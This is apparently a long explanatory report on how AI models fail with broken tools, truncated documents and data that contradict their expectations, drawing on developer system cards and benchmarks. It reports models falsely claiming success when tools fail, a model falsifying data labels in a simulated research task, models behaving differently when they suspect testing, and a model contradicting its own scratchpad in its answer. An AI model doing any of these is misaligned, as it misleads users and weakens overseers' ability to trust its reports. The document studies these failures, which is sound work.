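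OpenAI later revised both tests and added two other new models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to admit that the search was broken nearly 16 times as often as GPT-6 Sol, while the older Luna model failed to admit it just under 3 times as often as the newer one. These are all clear improvements, but users can't tell from a ratio how often a model will fail, because a tenfold drop could be from 50% to 5% or from 1% to 0.1%.

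The underlying rates would not describe ordinary use either. OpenAI chose coding tasks to elicit dishonesty, and it left out the standard instructions against such behavior that it gives the model in its own products. ChatGPT users should therefore see fewer false claims than the tests produced. Developers who build their own software on the model might not get this benefit unless they write similar instructions.

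OpenAI ran a monitoring program over a large sample of conversations representative of real ones. The program checked the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering, for any kind of deception. It flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. On a separate set of examples, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive responses. The share of correct flags could be lower on real traffic, because when deception is rare, even a small rate of false alarms accounts for a large share of the flags.

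For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, keeping each conversation up to the last turn and letting the new model write the rest. The monitor gave a low-severity flag to 13.6% of Astra's attempts and 19.5% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. These flags cover many kinds of misbehavior, but OpenAI's examples are overstating confidence and overclaiming success. Flags for deception and for concealed uncertainty also became less common. The work of OpenAI's staff is hardly typical, and another model simulated the tools' outputs.

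### Whether to call it deception

Companies and researchers describe very similar behavior in different words. Anthropic treats an invented tool result as a hallucination, and the June card describes errors of this type as "a self-awareness problem". OpenAI calls it deception when a response misrepresents the model's reasoning or the actions it took. In Dataconomy's *OpenAI research finds AI models can scheme and deliberately deceive users* (2025), OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba gives the example of a model that falsely says it did a great job on a website. He calls this a lie, though a "petty" form of deception.

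In everyday speech, deceiving people means trying to make them believe something that one takes to be false. Neither OpenAI's definition nor the one in the study of failing tools requires this. Guo and colleagues say that deception occurs when

Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

Here g is the user's goal, R is the agent's final report, τ is the full record of what the agent did, and Φ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The definition applies when the report looks like a success but the record shows a failure. Taken literally, it covers honest mistakes: an agent that included the total row when adding up the sales table, and reported in good faith that East's share was 30%, would count as deceiving the user. The judge in the experiments applied a narrower rule, asking whether the agent had disclosed the problem or its real source.

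The logs are better evidence than the definition, because an agent that has just recorded "Dose found: None" has the information that it found no dose. The honesty instruction provides further evidence, since agents that reported a failure when told to must have been able to detect it. Ignorance therefore can't be the whole explanation. It is a more plausible explanation in Anthropic's test, where the model gets no error message about the missing tool.

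An agent can have the information without intending to mislead. Guo and colleagues write of "deliberate concealment" at one point, but they also suggest causes that don't involve such intent, including training that favors complete-looking answers and error messages that the agent treats as minor glitches. An agent could pass over an error because its training made a complete-looking answer the most likely continuation, regardless of whether that answer would mislead the user.

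A tester could look for intent by changing what the false statement would achieve and seeing whether the model still makes it. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, did something similar with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reports that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models. When the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm that welfare, Astra falsified labels in none of 20,000 runs, compared with about 34 expected at the earlier rate. This suggests that the falsification depended on its consequences, as one would expect if it had a purpose. But the explanation may simply have made the model more careful with the data.

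The broken-tool tests contain no comparison of that kind. They show that models make false reports, often when they had the information to make true ones. "Deception" is a reasonable label if readers understand it in OpenAI's sense, but it suggests a motive that these tests did not measure. The motive matters because clearer error messages and a space in the form for "could not open the file" should help with a model that glosses over problems, but would do much less against one that was trying to hide them.

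### When developers test their own models

A developer can do things that outsiders usually can't, such as test its models before release, read their chains of thought and replay real conversations. It can also run the same prompts on each new model, which makes comparisons between models the most useful part of these results. The companies have an interest in reporting progress, but they have published unflattering figures too, such as the fall in Mythos 5's honesty about missing attachments.

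The rates depend heavily on the developer's choices. Anthropic picked prompts that one particular model had failed on. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on the kinds of failure it had trained the model to admit. A developer's test can prove that a failure happens and show whether it has become rarer under the same conditions, but not that it has disappeared elsewhere.

These tests are also harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested. A request to search the web may look like a test to a model with no working search tool. If the model admits the problem because it suspects that someone is checking, its score will overstate its honesty with users who don't check. However, OpenAI points out that a model may be careless because it wrongly believes it is in a toy environment, in which case the test would make it look worse than it is.

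Such suspicion is common in some tests. Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra voiced it in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Because of those rates and a test period of only three days, Apollo did not consider Astra's low rate of misbehavior substantial evidence about its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. When OpenAI replayed coding tasks with Astra, the model showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases. The rate was 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from several models.

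OpenAI checked whether suspicion of being tested could explain Astra's better results in the replay. It excluded every task in which either model had voiced suspicion and recounted the more serious flags. Astra still received about 57% fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all the tasks. Voiced suspicion is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement, but a model might also suspect a test without writing it down. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos 5 for sabotage of safety research and raised the same problem. According to Anthropic, the institute found that every model it tested could tell its evaluations from real use when asked, and that it was unclear whether models could act on this without saying so.

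Critics of the Astra card think OpenAI is too reassured by its results. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* argues that some of the model's apparent improvement may be a warning sign. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that the card uses only three evaluations to compare how often Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol reason about being graded or monitored. The three that OpenAI discusses most closely involve blocked commands, a planted security target and messages from other agents. None involves a broken search tool, so they don't show how much Astra's suspicion that it was being tested contributed to its tenfold improvement on the test with one.

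## Tests with long documents and partly delivered files

A product can also accept a whole report but let the model answer from only part of it. A search tool may pass on only the few passages that best match the question, or software may cut the text to fit the context window without notice, which is known as *silent truncation*. Both limit the model's access to the report. The model may also receive the whole text but overlook some of it, which is a failure of interpretation.

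### A count over 300 pages

Suppose a county publishes a 300-page report on its bridges, with one bridge to a page. Eighty-four of the bridges failed inspection, but no page gives the total. A user uploads the report and asks how many bridges failed. The product splits each page into two passages, 600 in all, and its search tool gives the model the ten that best match the question. Nine describe failed bridges and one explains the inspection rules. The model reads all ten correctly and answers that nine bridges failed.

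The model could not have found all 84 failures by reading the ten passages more carefully. If each passage covers at most one bridge, ten passages can show at most ten failures. If only 40 bridges had failed and the search had returned the same passages, the model's input would have been identical, so the model could not have determined from it whether the answer was 84 or 40.

Extrapolating from the retrieved passages doesn't work either. Nine failures in ten passages would suggest 270 in the whole report, which is too high because the tool chose passages that resembled a question about failure. Ten pages drawn at random would give a fairer estimate, but its typical error would be about 42 bridges, half the true number. A count needs a procedure that goes through every page, such as a script or an agent that keeps a tally.

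For a question about one particular bridge, retrieval can work better than reading everything. In *UNREAL* (2026), a model that received selected passages did better on LOFT, a long-context benchmark, than one that read the full context, regardless of how many passages the researchers selected.

The same question gives different wrong answers when the text goes missing in other ways.

| What reached the model | Its answer (correct: 84) |
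|---|---|
| Ten retrieved passages | 9 |
| Pages 1–100 and 201–300, with 58 failures | 58 |
| All 300 pages, but the model overlooked 13 failures | 71 |

### How to tell what went wrong

Users can't tell the cause from the answers alone, and 58 and 71 both look plausible. For retrieval, the best evidence is a record of the passages that the tool returned. If the product lists ten short excerpts as its sources, the user knows that the model did not count across 300 pages. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) gets a similar record by requiring models to answer a question about a text of up to a million characters and cite the sentences that support the answer.

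A tester can detect truncation by comparing the length of the converted file with the length of the text that the model received. If those figures aren't available, the tester can put a distinctive fact on every tenth page and ask about each one. If the model can't answer any question about pages 101 to 200, that block has probably been cut. Researchers also cut texts this way. *HeadMem* (2026) uses questions from LongBench, another long-context benchmark, and removes the middle of any input too long for the model's window. Even the "FullKV" condition, which reads its whole input, receives the text after this cut. The paper states this clearly, but a reader who saw only the label could easily assume that the model had the complete document.

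If the text did arrive, the tester can give the model just the relevant part and ask again. If the model answers correctly from the extract but wrongly from the full text, it could understand the passage but did not use it properly among the rest. *Context Rot* (2025), by the retrieval software company Chroma, includes a test like this with 306 questions about long chat histories. The models received each question twice, once with a history averaging 113,000 tokens and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All the models did significantly better with the short version. Letting them reason before answering improved both results but did not close the gap.

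In one case, a user asked how many days passed between a gardening workshop and planting tomatoes. Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the chat history did not give the dates, although it did. So a model's statement that something is missing is weak evidence that it is.

With the short version, the model also doesn't have to find the relevant parts, so the gap does not measure the effect of length alone. But *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that longer inputs lower performance even when the model retrieves the evidence perfectly.

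### Finding a planted sentence

*Lost in the Middle* (2023) found that models of the time used information at the start or end of their input better than information in the middle. The usual test since then has been the "needle in a haystack", in which a tester plants one unrelated sentence, the needle, in a long text and asks the model about it.

The best models now get nearly perfect scores on this kind of test. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, reports on his blog that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on OpenAI's eight-needle benchmark at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% at 512,000 to a million. *Lost in the Middle* is therefore a poor guide to how well current models find a planted fact. But *SCOUT* (2026) warns that near-perfect needle scores create an "illusion" that long texts are a solved problem. In the simplest version of the test, the question and the needle share words, so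 a model can find the needle by matching them.

*NoLiMa* (2025), by Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, removes most of this overlap. For example, the needle is a statement that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, and the question is which character has been to Helsinki. To answer, the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. The researchers tested 12 models, with 7,540 tests at each text length. GPT-4o fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, a quarter of its advertised window.

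In a further experiment at 32,000 tokens, accuracy was 98.5% when the question repeated words from the needle, 56.2% when it required one step of association, and 25.9% when it required two. The text contained the needle in all three cases. Missing background knowledge can't explain all of the loss, because the models answered similar questions well when the text was short.

Smaller models still have this difficulty. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports NoLiMa scores for two small open models from Alibaba. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 30.6% to 4.0%. The paper's method uses the question to adjust how a model handles the positions of words. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's scores to 56.5% and 29.1%, so the model had been failing to use information already in its context window.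 These results are weak evidence about the largest models of 2026, which may do far better.

### Similar passages and longer texts

Chroma also ran its own needle tests on 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It kept the question and the needle the same but placed the needle at 11 positions in texts of eight lengths. The needle's position made no notable difference, unlike in the 2023 study. Accuracy fell as the text grew, and it fell faster when the question was less similar to the needle.

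Real documents often contain *distractors*, passages that nearly answer the question. Chroma asked models for the best writing advice from a college classmate, which was to write every week. One distractor gave a college professor's advice to write every day. Even a single distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. When distractors were present, the Claude models tended to respond that they could find no answer, while the GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer, which is worse for somebody relying on it.

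This is a problem for search tools, because they are designed to return passages that resemble the question. UNREAL tested this with NoLiMa questions and always included the right passage. Wrong passages chosen by a search did more harm than the same number chosen at random, and the difference grew with the number of passages. Raising the limit from ten passages to 100 could therefore bring in more of the failed bridges but also more near-matches, such as bridges that failed an earlier inspection and have since passed.

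Chroma found that all 18 models did better when the sentences of the surrounding text were in random order than when they formed coherent essays. It suggests that the structure of a text affects how models process it, but does not claim to know why. Chroma may have a commercial interest in showing that long inputs work badly, but it has published the code, so others can repeat the tests.

### Noticing that something was removed

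In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested models on an easier task than recognizing a truncated document unaided. They gave models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines deleted, then asked for the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and proposed changes to program code. The whole input averaged only 5,000 tokens, and a simple program could solve the task.

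The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of listed lines that were really missing) with recall (the share of missing lines that the model listed):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

This penalizes a model that just copies out the original. Its recall would be 100% but its precision about 10%, for an F1 of 18%.

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average, 71.2%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 69.6%, both using extra reasoning. No model scored above 40% on code. Mixtral-8x7B, an older open model, averaged 14.7%, although it scored perfectly on the needle-in-a-haystack test at the same length. When Fu and colleagues added lines instead of deleting them, the three models they tried scored about 99.5% on poetry and at least 86.2% on code.

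They suggest that the cause is *attention*, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of its input. Attention can pick out an added line but not a deleted one, because the deleted line is no longer in the input. To test this, they put the words "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now without extra reasoning, rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and Llama 4 Maverick from 40.2% to 62.1%. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since the marker also turns the task into a search for visible words.

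The practical lesson is better supported than the explanation. Software that has to shorten a file should mark the cut in the text, as Claude Code does with its partial-view notice. A model that receives a truncated report normally has no original to compare it with, so it would probably do worse than these scores suggest, but a jump from page 100 to page 201 is easier to spot than a few scattered missing lines. All the models in the study date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the exact scores are out of date.

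### Tracing links and adding up

Other tests require the model to use many parts of the text together. GraphWalks, a benchmark from OpenAI, fills the context window with a list of one-way links between items whose names are random strings. In the "parents" task, the model must list every item that links directly to a given one. In the "BFS" (breadth-first search) task, it must start from one item and list every item a given number of links away, so an early mistake can make every later step wrong. Anthropic published these F1 scores in June 2026, for problems of about 256,000 and one million tokens.

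| Model | Parents, 256K → 1M | BFS, 256K → 1M |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.96 → 97.5 | 91.1 → 79.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 99.9 → 95.5 | 85.7 → 74.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.3 → 83.3 | 85.9 → 68.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.1 → 58.5 | 73.7 → 45.4 |

Mythos 5's result on the parents task is impressive because the model has to find every matching link in a text the length of several novels. Evidently, a model can search a long input thoroughly when the target is an exact string. The BFS scores are lower, and they fall further for every model except GPT-5.5, which loses slightly more on parents.

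The scores in the table are only roughly comparable between companies. The GPT-5.5 scores come from OpenAI's own announcement, while Anthropic corrected the scoring rule and reworded the BFS question for its models. Chroma also objects to the test's design, because a longer problem contains a larger network, which is harder to trace regardless of the length of the text. The drop in scores between 256,000 and a million tokens therefore reflects both greater length and greater difficulty.

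OOLONG-synth is closer to the bridge question. It joins many small classification tasks into one long document, and its questions are about the collection as a whole. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the full documents, so a search tool could not have caused its errors. The model scored between 0.479 and 0.718 out of 1 on OOLONG-synth across six settings. It scored between 0.929 and 0.954 on RULER, an older long-context benchmark that leading models have largely mastered. A model can therefore do very well on a standard test like RULER and still be unreliable at totals, even when it has the full text.

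### Advertised length, test scores and products

An advertised context length measures only how much text a model can accept. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* page lists a window of one million tokens, and *The Position Curse* (2026) gives 1,050,000 for GPT-5.5, the model that scored 45.4 on the longest BFS problems. The same paper reports that models struggle to locate the last few items in a list. Modarressi and colleagues calculate an "effective length", the longest text at which a model keeps at least 85% of its short-text score. For GPT-4o this was 8,000 tokens, against an advertised 128,000. But effective length depends on the task, and it would be much higher for a search for exact words.

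A test score describes a model under the tester's conditions. Customers cannot reproduce Anthropic's million-token GraphWalks results through its public interface because the problems exceed the interface's limit. Most of these tests also use random strings, planted sentences or poems with lines removed, rather than anything like an ordinary file. This makes the cause of an error easier to isolate but leaves unclear how often the error would occur with a contract or a set of accounts.

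The product also affects how much of a document the model receives. Under the ChatGPT Enterprise scheme described earlier, the model would receive roughly the first 170 pages of the bridge report and see the rest only through a search, however well it had scored on needle tests. Products also change independently of the window's size. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, Codex gained a new way to preserve and retrieve earlier material once the window is full when the company released its newest model.

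A product can also do better than its model's reading scores suggest, for instance by running a script over all 300 pages of a report. The surest way to find out is to ask the product for a count from a report where the answer is already known.

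## Tests in which the data contradict expectations

A model can receive a whole file that is short enough to read easily and still describe what files of that kind usually contain. If the file is typical, testers can't tell whether the model read it or guessed, because both give the same answer. They therefore use data that contradict the model's *prior expectation*, which is what it would predict from its training before seeing the data. *Real signals or artificial stereotypes?*, by the mathematician Adam Kucharski (2026), does this with survey responses. *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see*, by Couch and Altman (2025) of the data software company Posit, does it with plots.

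### Countries with identical answers

Kucharski's first file contained 2,000 simulated responses about emotions. He labeled them UK, added an exact copy labeled US and shuffled the 4,000 rows. Then he asked Microsoft Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, how the two countries' responses differed. Copilot described differences in tone, intensity and wording, even though the two sets were identical.

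For the second file, a language model wrote 200 statements about career hopes, and Kucharski copied all of them under each of the labels US, UK, France, Germany and Italy. Copilot again reported national differences. When he asked it to dig deeper, it counted keywords and correctly got the same result for every country. It then contradicted that count with a finer breakdown, which showed Italians as three times as likely as Britons to want a career in the arts and Americans as 1.5 times as focused on business as the French, when both ratios should have been exactly 1.

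The breakdown is more worrying than the first answer. Copilot gave numbers that contradicted a correct count already in the conversation, and a user skeptical enough to ask for figures would have come away more convinced.

It isn't clear how much of the file Copilot used. The keyword count suggests that it could open the file, but the comparison of countries may have come from a few rows or none. A reader of Kucharski's post wondered whether Copilot would draw the same conclusions without any data, but the post does not report a test of this.

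Kucharski's wording may have made the error more likely, because the question "How do US and UK differ in their responses?" implies that they differ.

### Differences between countries with no names

The career results match familiar national stereotypes, so the country names might have caused them. To test this, Frailey (2026), in *Don't Trust LLMs with Open-Ended Text Analysis*, replaced the names in Kucharski's two files with "country one", "country two" and so on. He also asked Copilot to "look for differences", which allows for there being none, and he expected it to find none this time.

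Copilot reported differences between the countries anyway. It described the first country's emotional language as vivid and metaphorical and the second's as more direct and absolute. In the career data, it assigned each numbered country a real flag, giving the Canadian flag to Country 1, which it called practical and service-oriented, and the German flag to the "structured, professional" Country 4.

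Kucharski's experiments could not separate expecting the groups to differ from expecting them to differ in a particular way. Frailey removed the basis for expecting a particular difference, and Copilot still made the error, so it did not need a stereotype to report a difference. Stereotypes still matter because they make an invented difference more believable. A reader told that Country 4 was German might have thought the description fitted.

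Expectations can also make differences between groups look much too large. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compares real survey answers with answers from models playing the respondents. In the US General Social Survey, political views account for about 10% of the variation in people's attitudes to gender roles. In the models' answers, they appear to account for 60–69%. For confidence in banks, the real figure is about 1.5% and the highest model figure is about 67%. The study shows that a model would greatly exaggerate political divisions if it filled in a comparison of political groups from expectation. It doesn't show how the models would analyze a file, because they had no survey data to read.

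### Products that caught the duplication

Some products gave the right answer. Frailey sent the same files and questions to Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote and ran Python scripts before replying. It found that the 4,000 emotion responses contained only 400 different statements, each equally common in both countries, and suggested that the data might be a test. The Decoder's *Why you shouldn't leave model selection on default in Copilot* describes a repeat of the career experiment with four products.

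| Tester | Product and setting | Data | Caught the duplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kucharski | Copilot, Auto | Emotions, careers | No |
| Frailey | Copilot, Smart | Emotions, careers | No |
| Frailey | Copilot, Think deeper | Emotions | No |
| Frailey | Claude Opus 4.6 | Emotions, careers | Yes |
| The Decoder | Copilot, Auto | Careers | No |
| The Decoder | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Careers | No |
| The Decoder | Copilot and Gemini, thinking models | Careers | Yes |
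| The Decoder | ChatGPT Instant | Careers | Yes |
| The Decoder | Claude Opus 4.7 | Careers | Yes |

ChatGPT and Claude switched to longer reasoning without being told to and counted the statements in Python. The products that failed answered with stereotypes instead, and some of their answers included quotations that appeared to come from the file.

Copilot's slower settings gave conflicting results. One detected the duplication in the career data, but another missed it in the emotion data. The testers may have used different versions of Copilot, and each result seems to come from very few conversations. The table shows that the failure happens but can't be used to estimate how often.

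The default setting matters most, because few people change it. Kucharski used the Copilot included with an ordinary Microsoft 365 business account, and he cites a report that this version accounted for about 97% of Copilot use. A capable model can also make mistakes. Kucharski mentions follow-up experiments by other people in which Claude spotted the fake data but miscounted the statements on one run, and hallucinated on another when the prompt gave it the role of a "statistics expert".

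### Responses in people's own words

Kucharski warns that counting identical responses will not solve the problem in real surveys. People who feel the same way rarely write the same sentence, so a script would find almost no exact copies. The model would have to interpret the responses instead, and it could easily fall back on its expectations.

Frailey's last experiment comes closer to this situation. He had Claude write 1,000 different survey responses, randomly assigned them to five numbered countries and asked for a new comparison. Claude produced charts and described "real but moderate" differences in features such as the opening verb and how certain the respondents sounded.

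This mistake is subtler than Copilot's. The differences may well have been in the file, but they came from the random assignment. Suppose 20% of the responses began with "I dream" and each country had about 200 responses. Chance alone would typically put the highest country six or seven percentage points above the lowest, and comparing many such features would turn up some larger gaps. An analyst can check for this by repeatedly shuffling the country labels and seeing how often a gap that large appears.

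Agents make the same mistake with numerical data, even when they run code. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) gave agents datasets with no real relationship and asked for a conclusion on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). One agent gave a score of 80 to the idea that people with children have fewer extramarital affairs. The vast majority of the "yes" conclusions came from agents that misunderstood statistical significance or tried several statistical models and relied on the most significant result.

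A common alternative is to have a model classify the responses one at a time and then count the categories. Kucharski points out that the model then can't see the whole dataset, so it may judge responses inconsistently, and that its judgments may also be biased. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tests for such bias. The researchers wrote 211 short biographies and varied only the person's name. They collected about 4 million answers from models and compared how often the models answered yes for a minority name and for a White name. As the title indicates, the answers reproduced racial stereotypes.

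Hiding the country label in Kucharski's files while the model classifies each response would prevent the model from using the label, although spelling or place names in a real response might still reveal the country. The results could be added up by country afterward.

### Familiar plots with the trend reversed

Couch and Altman's test grew out of an attempt to find out whether a data analysis agent could see its own plots. As Couch and Altman (2026), in *Agents for correct, transparent, and reproducible data analysis*, recount, they asked the agent to plot horsepower against miles per gallon in *mtcars*, a small table of car models that comes with the programming language R. Powerful cars usually travel fewer miles per gallon, so the points normally slope downward. Before the agent made the plot, they secretly changed the horsepower column:

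new horsepower = highest horsepower in the table − true horsepower

This reverses the trend without changing its strength, so the points now sloped upward. The agent still reported a strong negative association.

They first suspected that the image was not reaching the model properly. To check, they had the agent run code that drew between three and ten points in a random color. The agent correctly reported three cyan points, which it could hardly have guessed. Images were reaching the model, so the mistake about the cars was one of interpretation.

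The two then built a test called bluffbench, which included 11 well-known datasets they had altered in this way. They ran each one three times on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three models described the upward slope in *mtcars* as downward. Overall, the models were right about 10% of the time.

Real analysts seldom work with secretly altered copies of famous datasets, so Couch and Altman also invented 13 datasets whose names suggested a different pattern from the one in the data. In one, the exam scores of 75 students were almost unrelated to study time overall, but students who studied about 20 to 25 hours a week scored far higher than the rest. All three models noticed this group, but Claude combined what it saw in the plot with what it expected, adding that more study went with slightly better scores on average. The models scored roughly 50–65% on the invented datasets.

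In *LLMs interpret plots well, until expectations interfere*, Altman and Couch (2026) tested whether the models could read plots at all by making control plots from data with neutral names such as "x" and "y". They also tried giving the models the finished image instead of having them write the plotting code.

| Model | Neutral plot, model writes the code | Neutral plot, image only |
|---|---|---|
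| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 87% |

These are good scores, but the same three models largely failed on the altered datasets. In the altered *diamonds* dataset, larger diamonds were cheaper than small ones, and none of the models ever reported that.

The models in the original test had lower control scores, at 67–85%. These are still far above 10%, so poor vision cannot explain most of the failures on the well-known datasets. It might explain many of the failures on the invented datasets, where the gap was much smaller.

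Gemini 3 Pro often made up data and plotted them instead of the data it was supposed to use, so Altman and Couch do not treat its scores as a measure of how well it reads plots.

### Attempts to make models report the plot

Altman and Couch tried several remedies and reported that telling the models to look carefully at the plot and to set aside what they already knew made little difference.

They then asked the model to write itself a memo before answering, describing only what was visible and ignoring the axis labels. This raised accuracy to 92% on the invented datasets but had no effect on the altered ones. In one example from their talk, the model wrote in its private scratchpad that the association was oddly positive, then told the user it was negative. Giving Claude Opus 4.5 an extra 2,000 tokens of reasoning along with the memo also helped only on the invented data.

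One attempted remedy used a second copy of the same model, which had not seen the conversation and was told to ignore the axis labels and describe the plot. Its descriptions were fairly accurate, but the main model typically doubted or ignored them. In the *diamonds* case, the copy correctly described a downward slope, but the main model then reported an upward one.

This is strong evidence that poor vision did not cause the error in that case, because the description gave the correct answer in words. A person might also doubt such a description, since the real *diamonds* data are well known and slope upward. But a careful person would mention the conflict, whereas the model reported the familiar upward trend without comment.

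Finally, Altman and Couch wrote the correct description into the start of the model's reply, which Claude models allowed developers to do. The model then contradicted that description in the rest of the reply. Accuracy appeared to rise, but mostly because the grader gave credit for the sentence they had supplied.

The second copy did well because it ignored the labels, but Altman and Couch reject ignoring labels as a general solution. An analyst needs to know that a column contains prices or doses to judge whether a pattern makes sense. They want a model that uses this knowledge but revises its expectations when the plot contradicts them, and none of their instructions reliably produced this behavior.

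### The rise from 9% to 73%

Newer models did much better. Posit (2026) lists each model that set a record on the altered datasets. The percentages match whole numbers of correct runs out of 33, the total for three runs on each of 11 datasets.

| Model | Released | Score | Correct runs out of 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 9% | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 12% | 4 |
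| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 33% | 11 |
| Gemma 4 26B | March 2026 | 39% | 13 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 73% | 24 |

The rise from 3 to 24 is far too large to be due to chance. But Fable 5 led Gemini 3.5 Flash by only two runs, and repeated runs on the same dataset are not independent evidence, so the order of these two models means very little. Fable 5 may also be better than its score, because in almost all of its failures a safety filter for biology questions had passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

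Posit had published the test and several articles about it, so the newer models may have been trained on some of this material and could score well by recognizing the trick. Posit partly addressed this concern in July by trying the same kind of trick in new, more realistic conversations, where the models mostly were not fooled. In another variation, Posit asked the models to transform the data, then showed them a plot of the original relationship. The models reliably pointed out that the plot looked unchanged.

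Memorized answers would not have been enough for these versions. The models might still have learned from such tests to look out for tampered plots in general, but that would also help real users, unless the models did so only in conversations that resembled a test.

Results on one test of expectations are also a poor guide to results on another. Gemini 3.5 Flash was among the best models at reading reversed plots, but in The Decoder's experiment it reported national differences between five identical sets of statements. Reading a plot and comparing a thousand written answers are different tasks, and an app may run the same model with different tools or settings.

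Posit has an interest in these findings because it sells tools for data analysis. It found that three of four models were more accurate on the invented datasets with its own product, Posit Assistant, than with a minimal harness, and that the fourth did about equally well with both. Posit attributes the improvement to some combination of factors in the product's instructions. The software that assembles those instructions is not open source, but users can ask the agent to show the instructions. Posit also argues that people should keep pace with an agent and check its work, and it designed its product for working that way. However, the company has published the test and logs from the original runs, so others can repeat the test. The two best models on its later test were also missing from the August price list for its subscription service (Posit, 2026).

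### Faults that only a careful analyst would notice

By mid-2026 the original test was becoming too easy, so Posit replaced it with bluffbench2, which does not rely on a trick (Altman and Couch 2026, *AI Newsletter*). An agent with access to R first does some routine work, such as loading a file and making a few tables. The conversation includes irrelevant automatic reminders like those that real coding tools insert. The user then asks for a plot of data with a subtle fault, such as readings from a stuck sensor, two swapped columns or mixed units.

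In one example, a plot of body mass index against cholesterol shows an ordinary cloud of points, but about 30 of them lie exactly on a straight line because somebody had used a formula to fill in one study site's cholesterol values. An analyst who overlooked this would treat made-up values as patients' results.

The agent gets a full point if it mentions the fault without being asked. If it doesn't, the user asks what it sees in the plot, and the agent gets half a point if it mentions the fault then. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest, at 16%. None of OpenAI's models scored above 10%.

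The latest published results, from August, still have a top score of 16.35% and add a score of 13.46% for Kimi K3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights (Posit, 2026). These figures are consistent with 8.5 and 7 points out of 52, which would put Kimi K3 only 1.5 points behind. Posit had just added Kimi K3 to its subscription service and recommends it for data analysis, which is a reason for caution about results from such a small test. The scores predate newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which may do better.

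Posit says that only an attentive analyst would excel at bluffbench2, but it has not published scores for people. Many analysts would probably overlook some of these faults, so a score of 16% doesn't show how far the models are behind human analysts.

### Expectation or limited sight

Altman and Couch explained the two sets of failures differently. They concluded from bluffbench that models could see the plots but that their expectations overrode what they saw. Vo and colleagues, whom Altman and Couch cite, found a similar result for photographs in 2025. Models counted a dog's legs correctly when it had four but failed when it had five.

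Altman and Couch mainly attribute the bluffbench2 results to models' limited ability to see the faults in plots. An earlier version of the cholesterol plot had about 50 points on the line instead of 30, and Claude Opus 4.8 consistently noticed them. They infer that models report such faults when they can see them. The scores support this inference. Since a late mention earned half a point, a model that scored 16.35% mentioned the fault in at most 33% of its runs. In the rest, it said nothing about the fault even when the user asked what it saw. A model that had noticed the fault but not brought it up should have mentioned it more often when asked.

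The two explanations are compatible because the tests differ in difficulty. A reversed slope across a whole plot is easy to see, so a model that misses it probably does so for some other reason than difficulty seeing it. Thirty aligned points among many others are hard to see, and knowledge of cholesterol would not lead a model to expect them or rule them out.

The evidence that limited sight caused the failures in bluffbench2 is weaker than the evidence that expectation caused those in the first test. In the first test, Altman and Couch ran control plots with neutral names and had a fresh copy of the model describe the image, but they describe no such checks for bluffbench2. If a fresh copy noticed the 30 points in the same image, limited sight could not explain the failure, and the cause would more likely be the long conversation or an assumption that the data were clean.

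The models sometimes added a fitted line, which shows the average trend, without being asked, and this may also have led them to miss faults. Fable 5 caught about a quarter of the faults in plots without a fitted line and none in plots with one. Gemini 3.5 Flash caught about a quarter without the line and under a tenth with it. The models chose when to add the line, so they may have added it more often to harder plots, which could explain some of the difference. It is plausible that the line itself also made faults harder to see, since in a plot like the cholesterol one it could partly cover the points that reveal the fault.

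The agents could also have found these faults by running code on the data. A short script can detect a sensor that repeats one value or a group of points on an exact line, just as Claude's scripts found the duplicated survey responses. Limited vision would explain why a model missed the fault in the picture, but not why it didn't check the numbers.

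## Benchmarks of data analysis on realistic files

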